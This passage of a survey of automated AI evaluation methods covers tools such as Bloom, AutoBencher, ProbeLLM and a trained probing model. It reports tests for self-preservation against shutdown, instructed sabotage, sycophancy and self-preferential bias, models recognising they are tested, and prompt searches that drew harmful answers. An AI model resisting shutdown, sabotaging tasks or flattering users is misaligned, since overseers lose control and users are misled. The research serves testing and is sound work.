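All the tasks in these experiments are text, and the target model gets one message and replies once. It can't use tools, ask a question or work over several days. Many behaviours take at least two turns to appear. For example, a diner who insists on the wrong total for a bill can't pressure the model until it has given the right one.

The model can also write at most 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) per response, or about 750 English words, which limits how much it can reason. The Llama model's endless loop would have failed at any length, but a model making slow progress on a long puzzle would fail at this limit too, and the two failures would look the same in the archive.

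In the first run, GPT-4o proposed the tasks, attempted them, decided which were new and judged the free-form answers. A gap in what it had learned could therefore affect every stage. For example, if GPT-4o wrongly put the spring clock change in April, it would write the wrong answer into the code and repeat it when it attempted the task, and the archive would record a success. In Sonnet's run, Sonnet proposed the tasks and GPT-4o did the rest. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check novelty in every run so that the runs would be comparable. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it means that all three archives depend on GPT-4o's judgments of what is new. Their published code lets users choose other models for checking and judging.

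All three models date from 2024, so their particular failures are a poor guide to current systems. Lu and colleagues suggest reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as the next targets, and expect them to be better at probing other models. The 2025 experiments don't test either idea.

### AC/DC: tasks and models that evolve together

In Automated Capability Discovery, the archive grows but the target model stays the same. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) change both at once in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. Sakana AI's system, AC/DC, keeps one archive of tasks and another of models. The system's code page, *AC/DC*, lists Automated Capability Discovery as an inspiration.

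AC/DC makes new models by merging old ones, which takes much less compute than training. It starts with at least three versions of the same base model, for example one tuned for general use, one for mathematics and one for code. To merge two of them, it calculates how each differs from the base model, mixes the differences and adds the mixture to the base. It then makes small random changes to the merged model. Each generation adds 8 new models to the 16 already active, and all of them attempt up to 250 tasks. A filter removes models that produce gibberish.

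The system then decides which models to keep. It records which tasks each one solved and always keeps the model with the best overall score. It rates the others by the tasks they can solve that better models can't, with more credit for tasks that many models fail. Suppose there are four tasks. Model A solves the first three, model B solves the first two and model C solves only the fourth. B scores higher than C, but A already solves both of B's tasks. C solves a task that A can't, so the system ranks C above B.

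This approach is a quality-diversity search without a grid. It distinguishes abilities by which tasks models solve or fail, so nobody has to define mathematics and biology as separate categories in advance. It can only distinguish abilities that the tasks reveal, so the task archive also has to change.

Every five generations, a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes new tasks. It is given one parent task and three others picked at random. The share of current models that solve the parent determines whether it is told to make that task harder, make it easier or write a new variant. Dai and colleagues control difficulty directly this way, whereas Lu and colleagues mostly leave it to the probing model.

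A judge model compares each new task with the three most similar ones in the archive. The large model also tries to solve its own task, runs the scoring code and corrects any problems. Finally, AC/DC removes tasks that none of the current models can solve and restores their parent tasks.

This last filter makes sense for someone building models, because a task that every model fails can't help them choose between models and may well be broken. Someone auditing a model has reason to keep such a task. If all the models fail on the clock change, either the answer key is wrong or they share a weakness that the auditor would want to know about, and the filter discards the task in both cases. Automated Capability Discovery keeps these failures, so a person has to sort the real ones from the faulty tasks.

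### How much broader are the evolved models?

Dai and colleagues judge a group of models by its coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\max_{i}\, c_{iq}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions, and $c_{iq}$ is 1 if model $i$ answers question $q$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum over the models is 1 for every question that at least one of them gets right. For example, if one model answers only the first and second of four questions correctly, and another only the second and third, each has an accuracy of 50%, but together they cover 75%.

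Coverage also rises when one model gets more tries. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly has an 83% chance of getting it right at least once in eight independent attempts. Dai and colleagues therefore compare eight evolved models with the ordinary general-purpose model asked eight times and with a much larger model asked once. The figures are average coverage, in per cent, on eight existing benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The evolution used none of these benchmarks.

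| Model family | Eight evolved models | Ordinary model, eight tries | Larger model, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 70.2 | 71.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0 | 74.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.8 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | 60.4 | 53.3 | 47.7 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise that the evolved models beat the larger models by about 10 points on average. Most of this advantage comes from the extra tries. The ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters reaches 68.7% with only three tries, which also beats the 72-billion-parameter version with one try. The evolved models score 2 points higher on average than the ordinary models given the same number of tries. Most of that gain comes from DeepSeek, and the three Qwen families gain about 0.4 points on average.

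High coverage is also useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer among the eight. When Dai and colleagues used automatic methods to select a single answer, the groups of eight scored about 7 points below GPT-4o on average, although they had been 3 points ahead on coverage.

The experiments better support inventing tasks continuously. Coverage for groups of eight was 3.6 points higher when the tasks evolved along with the models than when the models evolved on a fixed set of generated tasks. Removing only the novelty filter made a difference of about 1 point at most. In a small study, three expert reviewers rated about 69% of the generated tasks as unlike those in standard benchmarks, compared with 10% of tasks drawn from the benchmarks. So the loop can produce unfamiliar tasks that can be useful for selecting models.

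AC/DC is more a method for building models than for finding out what a given model can do. Its main product is a set of merged models, and its archive records the tasks that were useful in choosing them. A tester could run those tasks on an outside model, but the archive would be missing any task that all the evolving models failed.

### From single answers to web agents

The same loop can work with agents, models that take a series of actions to reach a goal. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou et al., 2025) applied it to web browsing. One model reads information about a website and proposes tasks that a user might want done there. An agent attempts them, and a third model, which can read images, decides whether the agent succeeded.

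Zhou et al. use these verdicts as rewards to train the agent. They report a relative improvement of around 50% on tasks and websites unseen in training, so an agent that had completed 20% of such tasks would now complete about 30%. The gain suggests that skills learned from the proposed tasks carry over to other sites, and that the automated verdicts are accurate enough to learn from.

An audit would need a different record of the same attempts, because a tester who reports that an agent can't cancel an order has to know whether that particular verdict was right. The website might have been down, or the agent might have stopped one click too early. A training system can tolerate some wrong verdicts as long as the agent improves on average. Each attempt also involves many actions, so it takes more compute to run and longer to check than a single reply. A loop that produced 5,000 such attempts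 would leave a tester with far more to read than the short answers in Lu and colleagues' archives.

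## Experiments that generate tests from a stated behaviour

In the experiments on free exploration, the probing model chose what to test. Other researchers named a behaviour first, such as flattering users, and had a model write the tests for it.

### Model-written questions

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) was an early, large attempt to generate tests from a stated behaviour. One part, on the risks of advanced AI, contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as desire for power and awareness of being an AI. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest.

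In *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024), researchers wrote a description of each behaviour and some example questions, 160 in all. A model then wrote one new question per request, with its output randomness set high. In a second request, a model decided which answers would show the behaviour. Paid online crowdworkers spot-checked the results.

One multiple-choice question asks the target model whether it will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without people double-checking. The model answers with a single letter, and choosing the option to start doing so today counts as power-seeking. This tests how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it acts when it has a chance to gain power.

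A widely cited result concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view. In these tests, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks for the model's view on the same question. Perez and colleagues found that larger models agreed with the user far more often. This held even for base models, which are trained only to continue text. The result was unexpected because there is no obvious reason for a base model to predict that the assistant in a dialogue shares the user's opinions.

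The trend did not appear in another developer's models. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) used one of the same question sets and found that the base model davinci favoured the user's view 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones, but two OpenAI models with further training were clearly more sycophantic.

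One of the original paper's authors replied that the two analyses might have used different statistics. For example, if a model gives the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every question, its average probability of agreeing is 55%, but agreement is the more likely answer on 100% of the questions. Switching to the original statistic gave very similar results, however, and restoring the original wording at the end of the prompt changed the figures by at most 3 points for the two models reported. The disagreement remains unexplained, so it is safest to treat the trend as a finding about the models that Perez and colleagues tested.

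### Errors and gaps in the questions

If the human-written and model-written questions in a category measure the same thing, a model should score about the same on both. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* found an average gap of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

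Some of the test items had obvious faults. A few gave the answer away in the choices, others contained no question, and some identical items appeared more than ten times. In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories, entire answer keys were reversed. A reversed key turns 12% into 88%, so these errors may account for some of the largest gaps.

The questions were also less varied than their number suggests. Software could use embeddings to distinguish human-written from model-written power-seeking questions 99% of the time, which indicates that the two groups differed in content. However, GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, gave the model-written questions a higher average quality score (8.1 out of 10) than the human-written ones (7.2).

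Newer models, more varied instructions and a filter for weak questions fixed many of the faults. They also cut the gap in responses to 2 or 3 points, but only when the generating model received a list of topics taken from the human-written questions. Without that list, the new questions were hardly more diverse than the old ones, with one measure of diversity rising by 2.9% on average and the other falling by 1%.

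Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already acknowledged some of these problems. It reports that models could write an evaluation in minutes instead of days or months, but that people still had to check it. It also warns that the generating model's biases and fabrications could skew the results in ways that are hard to untangle.

### Bloom: from a description to a rate

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Anthropic tool that generates conversations rather than multiple-choice questions, which can't show how a model behaves over a whole conversation. The tester starts with a seed file containing a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, the choice of models and settings such as the maximum number of turns.

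Suppose the behaviour is giving in to a customer who insists on a wrong total. Bloom works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples, then writes a fuller account of how the behaviour might arise and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios, perhaps a diner splitting a bill or a hotel guest disputing a charge. Each specifies the situation, the simulated user, the target model's instructions and any tools.
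3. **Rollout.** A probing model plays the user and makes up the tools' responses, while the target model answers as itself. The conversation, called a rollout, ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target model showed the behaviour. Another model then writes a report on the whole suite, meaning the full set of rollouts.

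The tester can also control how much the scenarios vary. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 scenarios has only ten distinct ones, plus four altered versions of each.

Bloom's main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score 7 or more. If $s_i$ is the score of rollout $i$ and $N$ is the number of rollouts, then

$$\text{elicitation rate} = \frac{\text{number of rollouts with } s_i \geq 7}{N}$$

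In one suite of 50 tests, the target model was told to show a trait labelled "contextual optimism". In Bloom's report, 60% of the scores were between 1 and 3, 24% were between 7 and 9, and the rest fell in between. The elicitation rate is therefore 12/50, or 24%.

The rate doesn't reflect how far scores fall above or below the cut-off. A suite in which every rollout scored 6 would have a rate of 0%, while one with a quarter of its scores at 7 and the rest at 1 would have a rate of 25%, despite a much lower average. The rate also varies by chance. With independent rollouts, the standard error of a 24% rate is about 6 percentage points for 50 rollouts and about 2.5 for 300. Rollouts that share a scenario are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

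### Four behaviours on 16 models

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours. They generated three suites of 100 rollouts for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. Claude Opus 4.1 generated, ran and judged all the tests.

- **Delusional sycophancy** means supporting a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs, for example that they can communicate with a pet by telepathy. These conversations had five turns.
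- **Instructed long-horizon sabotage** means completing a hidden harmful task during a long legitimate one. The target model's instructions contained the hidden task, so this measured ability and willingness to follow such an instruction more than any tendency to sabotage unprompted.
- **Self-preservation** means resisting shutdown or replacement. The target model acted in a simulated environment with no user.
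- **Self-preferential bias** means favouring itself when acting as a neutral judge, such as when it picks the best of several research abstracts and one carries its own name.

A model's rate on one behaviour was a poor predictor of its rate on another. In Anthropic's published results, Kimi K2 Thinking's rate was 2% on delusional sycophancy but between 42% and 74% on the other three behaviours. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0% on sycophancy and sabotage, 10% on self-preservation and 43% on self-preferential bias.

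Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had rates at or near zero on sycophancy and sabotage, but they and Grok 4 were also the only models that repeatedly indicated they were in a test. Some of the Claude models' good behaviour may depend on recognising the test. As with free exploration, the rates don't measure how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom for behaviours whose score depends on checking a correct answer, such as the total of a bill. Bloom's tools are also simulated, so deleting a file or sending a message has no real consequences.

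Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a later version of the tool and comes with 20 ready-made behaviours. Its judge also scores each conversation for realism and for signs that the target model recognised the test, which makes doubtful transcripts easier to find.

### The generating model changes the test

Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions to test for political bias, and found that the questions differed considerably between models. Each model wrote 100 questions from the same definition, and another model classified them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and nearly all of GPT-5's were neutral.

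Giving the model two example questions, one from each side of politics, made the generated questions more partisan in both directions. Giving it web access and pointing it to the two main American parties' websites made the questions more neutral and more focused on policy. In their main account, Gupta and colleagues find that reasoning effort had no meaningful effect, but in their appendix they report that turning extended reasoning off spread the questions almost evenly across the political spectrum.

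A tester might therefore find little bias in a model because GPT-5 wrote neutral questions. Using several models to generate the questions would help, as it did in Lu and colleagues' free exploration. But no configuration produced many questions about culture, even though the classification had a category for them. Models from four developers had this same gap, so adding more models might not have filled it.

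The choice of probing model also affects which behaviours are found. Gupta and colleagues gave four probing models the same scenarios to use on target models that had been instructed to show a particular quirk. One quirk was to become more and more cheerful as the conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the probing model, the instructed model's average score was only about 1 point above the ordinary model's, compared with about 6 points with the other three. Someone who used only GPT-5 could easily have concluded that the quirk was absent. Gupta and colleagues did have the impression that GPT-5 was best at simulating complex coding environments, but they didn't measure this.

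Comparisons between target models are somewhat more stable than the rates. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias under different settings and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W (0 is no agreement, 1 is complete agreement). W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 for conversation length and 0.38 for the probing model's reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in almost every case, but the order of the other three changed considerably. A published rate or ranking is therefore hard to interpret without the seed file.

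### Training a model to find the prompt

Bloom relies on general-purpose models that follow instructions. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained a model specifically for probing. It writes a single prompt meant to draw a chosen response from the target model. The goal can be an exact string of words or any response that fits a given description, called a rubric.

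Getting a model's response to a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. So Li and colleagues collected many prompts, recorded the target model's responses, and trained the probing model to predict each prompt from its response. After this stage, the probing model's prompts were usually on the right subject but often failed to produce the desired words.

The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The probing model wrote several prompts for each desired response. Software then measured how likely the target model was to give that response to each prompt, and DPO trained the probing model to favour prompts that made the response more likely.

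The second stage made the prompts more effective but also more alike. To make a model write "over the lazy dog", one can ask it to repeat those words or give it "The quick brown fox jumps" to continue. After the second stage, the probing model mostly asked for repetition, from which a tester learns little about the target model.

The full objective therefore rewards variety as well as success:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[\log p_m(y \mid x)] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m)$$

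Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the desired response, $p_m$ is the target model and $p_\theta$ is the probing model. The first term is high when the prompts elicit the desired response. The second measures how varied the prompts are, and the third penalises gibberish. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much variety and fluency count.

To pursue this objective, a third stage repeats the preference training several times, with a penalty for prompts that earlier rounds would have written. In round $i$, a prompt earns

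$$r_i(x,y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_\theta^{(i-1)}(x \mid y)$$

where $p_\theta^{(i-1)}$ is the average of the probing models from earlier rounds and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a request for repetition works 90% of the time, but the earlier models would write it half the time. It earns about 0.24. A prompt that works only 60% of the time, but that the earlier models would write once in a thousand attempts, earns about 2.94. The new round will favour the second prompt. Li and colleagues name this stage Frank-Wolfe, after the optimisation method it follows.

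The penalty is similar to the archive in novelty search, but it uses earlier models instead of stored examples. In a test on ordinary web text, the measure of variety fell from 0.90 to 0.40 with preference training alone. When Li and colleagues combined the models from four rounds, it rose to 1.43 and the best prompts also became more effective.

Rubrics needed an extra step. One model wrote a response that would satisfy the rubric, and a second model then searched for a prompt that would elicit it. Searching for the prompt directly worked much less well.

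### How often the trained models succeed

With 25 attempts per goal, the trained model got Llama 3.1 8B to produce 98.8% of a set of harmful sentences and to give harmful responses to all 50 requests in another set. It elicited common misconceptions in 85% of cases and behaviours described in a psychiatric manual in 81%. The later training stages added only a few points to these last two results, which were 82% and 76% after the first stage.

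As with coverage in AC/DC, repeated attempts raise these figures. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just over 7% per attempt would be enough to reach 85%. These rates show that the method can find a prompt that elicits the behaviour, but not that the target model often behaves this way.

Some of the successes are doubtful. One rubric was for the false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The successful prompt read like a passage from a horror story told by someone who had been bitten, and the target model continued in the same style. This is better evidence that the model can write fiction than that it holds a false belief. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their probing models sometimes exploited weaknesses in the judge.

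Training requires the target model's exact probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide. Li and colleagues therefore trained with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and tried the resulting prompts on other models. For the first stage, they also compared data from real user conversations, which may include attacks that people had devised, with entirely synthetic data. The table gives the success rates on the 50 harmful requests.

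| Target model | Real conversations | Synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

The prompts carried over well within the Llama family. Against the closed models, most of the success disappeared with the synthetic data, so the probing model may have relied on attacks that people had already invented. All of these target models are now old.

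### New circumstances for a known behaviour

Starting from a stated behaviour can still lead to unexpected tests and findings. Gupta and colleagues ran Bloom's test for self-preferential bias without any examples, and Claude Opus 4.1 generated a different kind of test from the one they had in mind. In one scenario, the target model had to rank three anonymous programs, one written in Claude's usual coding style. According to Bloom's report on another suite, an ordinary Claude model was most likely to form an inappropriate emotional bond when the user seemed isolated and vulnerable.

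A behaviour that nobody named is much harder to find this way, because the judge scores each transcript against the description of the stated behaviour. If a model gives the correct total for a bill but invents a service charge, a judge looking for sycophancy may give it a 1. Longer lists of behaviours help somewhat. Li and colleagues took 3,804 rubrics from the psychiatric manual, far more than a tester would think of alone. But the manual describes human disorders and might have no entry for a fault peculiar to language models.

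People can sometimes notice what the score leaves out. When Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more time to reason, its self-preferential bias fell because it more often recognised its conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, not because it chose more fairly among the options.

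## Experiments that search for one model's weaknesses

In all the tests in the previous section, a person named the behaviour to test. In adaptive testing, a person names only an area, such as history or Python programming, and each new test depends on what the target model got wrong in earlier tests.

A fixed benchmark asks the same questions regardless of which ones the model fails. Suppose a benchmark of 100 travel questions has two about clock changes, and the target model fails only those two. The tester sees a score of 98% and may never notice what the two failures have in common. An adaptive test would follow the first failure with a dozen more questions about clock changes.

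### AutoBencher: a search for hard topics

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searches for topics instead of single questions. The probing model, GPT-4, writes short descriptions of possible datasets, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution". The system then rates each description on four measures. Let $v_c$ be the list of accuracies that a group of models achieves on the dataset with description $c$.

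- **Salience** is 1 if the topic is important enough to test and 0 if it isn't. In history, economics and science, a topic counts as salient if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. In mathematics, people decided.
- **Difficulty** is the error rate of the best model: $1 - \max v_c$.
- **Separability** is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean: $\text{mean}(|v_c - \text{mean}(v_c)|)$.
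- **Novelty** is $1 - \text{RankCorr}(\hat{v}_c, v_c)$, where $\hat{v}_c$ is a prediction of the accuracies from the same models' scores on existing benchmarks. The rank correlation is 1 if the predicted and actual orders of the models match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Among the salient topics, the system looks for the one with the highest value of

$$J(c) = \text{Novelty} + \beta_1\,\text{Difficulty} + \beta_2\,\text{Separability}$$

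Li and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 1 and $\beta_2$ to 10 so that the three terms would have similar sizes. Suppose three models score 70%, 55% and 40% on questions about canals. The best model fails 30% of them, so difficulty is 0.30. The models lie 15, 0 and 15 points from their mean of 55%, an average of 10 points, so separability is 0.10. If the existing benchmarks predict this order, novelty is 0 and $J$ is 0.30 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.30. If they predict the reverse order, novelty is 2 and $J$ is 3.30.

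A topic's difficulty depends only on how well the best model does, so one model's failure doesn't raise it if another model does well. The topic can still rank high because of its novelty.

The search runs for eight rounds. In each round, the system gives GPT-4 all the earlier descriptions and the target model's accuracy on each, for example 90% on major events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science. GPT-4 then proposes five new descriptions meant to be harder. The system drops any that are not salient, writes 50 questions for each of the others and tests the target model on them. Novelty and separability require results from every model, so the system calculates them only at the end, when it picks the winning topic and writes a larger dataset for it. One run costs about $15.

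Showing GPT-4 the earlier accuracies led it to choose much harder topics. When Li and colleagues ran the system without this feedback, the best model's error rate on the resulting datasets was 26% in history, 21% in economics and 14% in science, compared with 44%, 32% and 48% with the feedback. Li and colleagues also report that the datasets are harder than existing benchmarks.

A probing model that writes questions from memory can't reliably test anything it doesn't know. AutoBencher avoids this by giving the probing model what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which the target model never sees. For history, GPT-4 writes each question and its answer using relevant Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it writes a program that calculates the answer. For questions in other languages, it writes the question in English and a translation system translates it. People who checked the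 answers found errors in about 5% of them.

A question can be flawed even if its answer is correct, though. One of the published questions on the Permian extinction asks what a carbon isotope ratio "below normal" is, which is hard to understand without the article it came from. Two others appear under the heading "probability of two dependent events", but both involve independent events. If a model failed those two, a tester who read only the heading would misidentify its weakness.

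The search found weaknesses that overall scores do not show. Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average on existing economics benchmarks but 16th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a much smaller model, ranked 8th on average but 2nd on Fordism. These models are now old, but the result shows how uneven a model's knowledge can be within one subject.

### ProbeLLM: when to dig and when to move on

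In AutoBencher, the probing model uses past scores to decide where to look next. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for much of this decision. Its system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine further. Each node in the tree stores a question, its reference answer, the target model's answer and whether the model failed. The search starts from benchmark questions that the target model has already failed, and every new question is based on an earlier one.

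New questions come from two kinds of search. Macro search looks for new areas. Software groups the earlier questions by similarity and picks a typical one from each group, and the probing model must write a question on a different topic from all of these. Micro search stays close to one question and changes a detail, such as a name. If the model being tested fails a question about a night train in March, Micro search might move the journey to October, while Macro search might switch to chemistry.

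The system keeps two counts for each node $u$. $N(u)$ is the number of new questions that have grown out of it, and $E(u)$ is the number of those that the target model failed. The observed failure rate is

$$\hat{p}(u) = \frac{E(u)}{\max\{1, N(u)\}}$$

Starting at the top of the tree, the system moves from each parent $u$ to the child $v$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCB}(v \mid u) = \hat{p}(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

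until it reaches a node that has room for another child. (If a count is 0, the formula uses 1 instead.) The square root is an exploration bonus, which is large for children that the search has rarely visited. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this bonus counts.

Suppose the search has visited a parent 20 times. Child A has produced 6 failures in 10 questions and child B has produced 1 in 2. With a weight of 0.5, A's value is 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87 and B's is 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the search picks B, which it has barely tested. With a weight of 0.1, A's value is 0.65 and B's is 0.62, so the search picks A, which has the higher failure rate. The search uses the same rule to choose between Macro and Micro search at the top of the tree.

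Basic MAP-Elites picks a parent at random from the filled cells. ProbeLLM's rule searches more where failures are common, but still returns to neglected questions because their bonus grows as the parent's visit count rises.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 target models, with 100 new questions for each of five starting benchmarks. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, used web search and Python to establish the answers, and judged the responses. The table shows the share of questions that each of seven target models failed. The last column is the average over all five benchmarks.

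| Target model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (MBPP) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 36% | 32% | 40% | 37% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 46% | 43% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 54% | 38% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 62% | 54% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 76% | 56% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 90% | 78% | 80% |

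With 100 questions per benchmark, each single-benchmark figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the small differences near the top could easily be chance. On four of the five benchmarks, questions deeper in the tree caused more failures, which suggests that the search finds where the target model is weak. An earlier automated method, AutoDetect, found error rates of 38% to 67% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 71% to 90% for ProbeLLM. But a search can reach a high error rate with many versions of the same hard question, so Huang and colleagues also group the failures into patterns.

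### Testing the skills with the most uncertain scores

In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) adapt their tests for a different purpose, which is to predict a model's score on every skill in a domain without testing them all. Their method, Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), tests the skills whose scores are hardest to predict.

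A probing model, o4-mini, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 skills and wrote 8,529 problems, about 109 per skill. Software turned each skill's description into an embedding and compressed it to a point on a two-dimensional map, where related skills tend to lie close together. Afkanpour and colleagues treat the target model's score as a function $f(z)$ of position $z$ on this map. They assume that $f$ is smooth, so a model's score on one skill helps predict its scores on nearby skills.

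To estimate $f$, they use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives every untested skill both a predicted score and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is:

$$\mathbb{V}[f(z)] = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}_z^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_z$$

Here $k$ measures how closely two skills are related. The vector $\mathbf{k}_z$ lists the values of $k$ between $z$ and each tested skill, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ lists them for every pair of tested skills. $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the scores, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The variance is small near tested skills and grows with distance from them.

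Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next skill to test. The first picks the skill with the largest variance, which may be an isolated skill whose score does little to predict the others. The second picks the skill whose result should most reduce the average variance over the untested skills. They tried both rules on o3-mini's scores, using half of the 78 skills for the search and the other half to check the predictions. The prediction error fell at a similar rate under both rules, but the second reduced the uncertainty faster.

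They plotted these changes but did not convert them into a number of tests saved. Each skipped skill saves about 109 problems, so testing only half of the skills would save roughly 4,260 problems per target model, if the predictions for the rest were good enough. The main comparison, between the two rules, doesn't show how much either would save over choosing skills at random.

The variance formula contains the positions of the tested skills but not the target model's scores on them. A bad result therefore doesn't send the search back to the same area, unless refitting changes the assumed smoothness of the scores. This makes ACE less likely to exaggerate weaknesses than a search that pursues failures, but also less likely to find a narrow one. If a model handles journey times, calendars and time zones well, a smooth function will predict that it handles clock changes well too, and the search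 may never test them.

Afkanpour and colleagues note that a tester could use other selection rules for other purposes. For example, they suggest an upper confidence bound for finding what a model is best at. ProbeLLM applies the same kind of rule to failures.

### Task elicitation: using the target model's reasoning

In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) show the probing model both the target model's answers and the reasoning the target wrote before each one. They first run the target on an existing benchmark. The probing model reads a selection of the target's right and wrong answers, proposes a failure mode, and writes new questions to test it. A judge model decides which of these questions the target gets wrong, and the system keeps the wrongly answered questions that differ enough from one another. It then groups these questions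 and writes a short description of each group, which Brown and colleagues call a task.

With GPT-4o as the probing model, the reasoning helped it write harder legal questions but made little difference to its questions about common misconceptions or about whether a remark was polite. Reasoning can show where a legal argument went wrong, but it may not help much when a model simply remembers a false fact.

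Brown and colleagues profiled five models and found hundreds of such tasks. For example, o3-mini was more likely to accept a false claim when the prompt repeated it, and GPT-4o confused historical law with current law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often missed sarcasm when it was worded politely.

Forecasts are harder to score because nobody knows the right answer yet. Brown and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing, and gives prices a 40% chance of falling if it passes, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made such errors because it linked progress in quantum computing too closely with progress towards artificial general intelligence. The choice of probing model also mattered. GPT-4o's average inconsistency score was 0.62 on questions from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 on questions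 from Llama 3.1 70B.

Questions written to defeat a strong model usually defeated weaker ones too. Many of the discovered weaknesses are therefore shared with other models, and a tester has to run the questions on those models to find out which weaknesses are specific to the target. The one exception was the forecasting questions aimed at o1-mini, which were unusually easy for other models, perhaps because o1-mini is a poor forecaster.

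A run uses about a million input tokens to produce around 50 usable questions. Brown and colleagues admit that these question sets are small and noisy compared with ordinary benchmarks. They also point out that scores from adaptive tests are hard to interpret, which is partly why their method produces written descriptions.

### Agents: does the same mistake happen again?

An agent can fail at many points in a task, and the final result often doesn't show which one. If a report is missing, the agent may have been unable to do the calculation, or it may have done it but not saved the file. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests which explanation is right by checking whether the mistake recurs in new tasks. Yue Huang, who led this work, also led ProbeLLM.

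The search starts from benchmark tasks that the agent has failed. A model builds a new version of each task, with a working environment, a program that checks the result and a reference solution. The reference solution has to pass the check, and an agent that does nothing has to fail it. The system also inspects the checking program's code, and a separate agent reviews the task for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers. These precautions matter more here than for single questions, because a failure caused by a broken environment can look the same as one caused by the agent.

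When the agent fails, a model reads the record of the agent's actions and proposes a cause, including the condition that triggered the mistake. It then writes what Huang and colleagues call sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change the subject, the data or the file format. If the agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling task might be to query a database and save the result. A judge model checks whether the agent repeats the mistake.

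The agent attempts each sibling task three times, and the mistake counts as recurring in a task if it appears in at least one attempt. If there are at least three sibling tasks and the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them, the system classifies it as agent behaviour. If it never recurs, the system treats it as specific to the original task. Anything in between counts as weak evidence.

This rule is fairly generous. Suppose that a mistake occurs in 30% of attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in three attempts is

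$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

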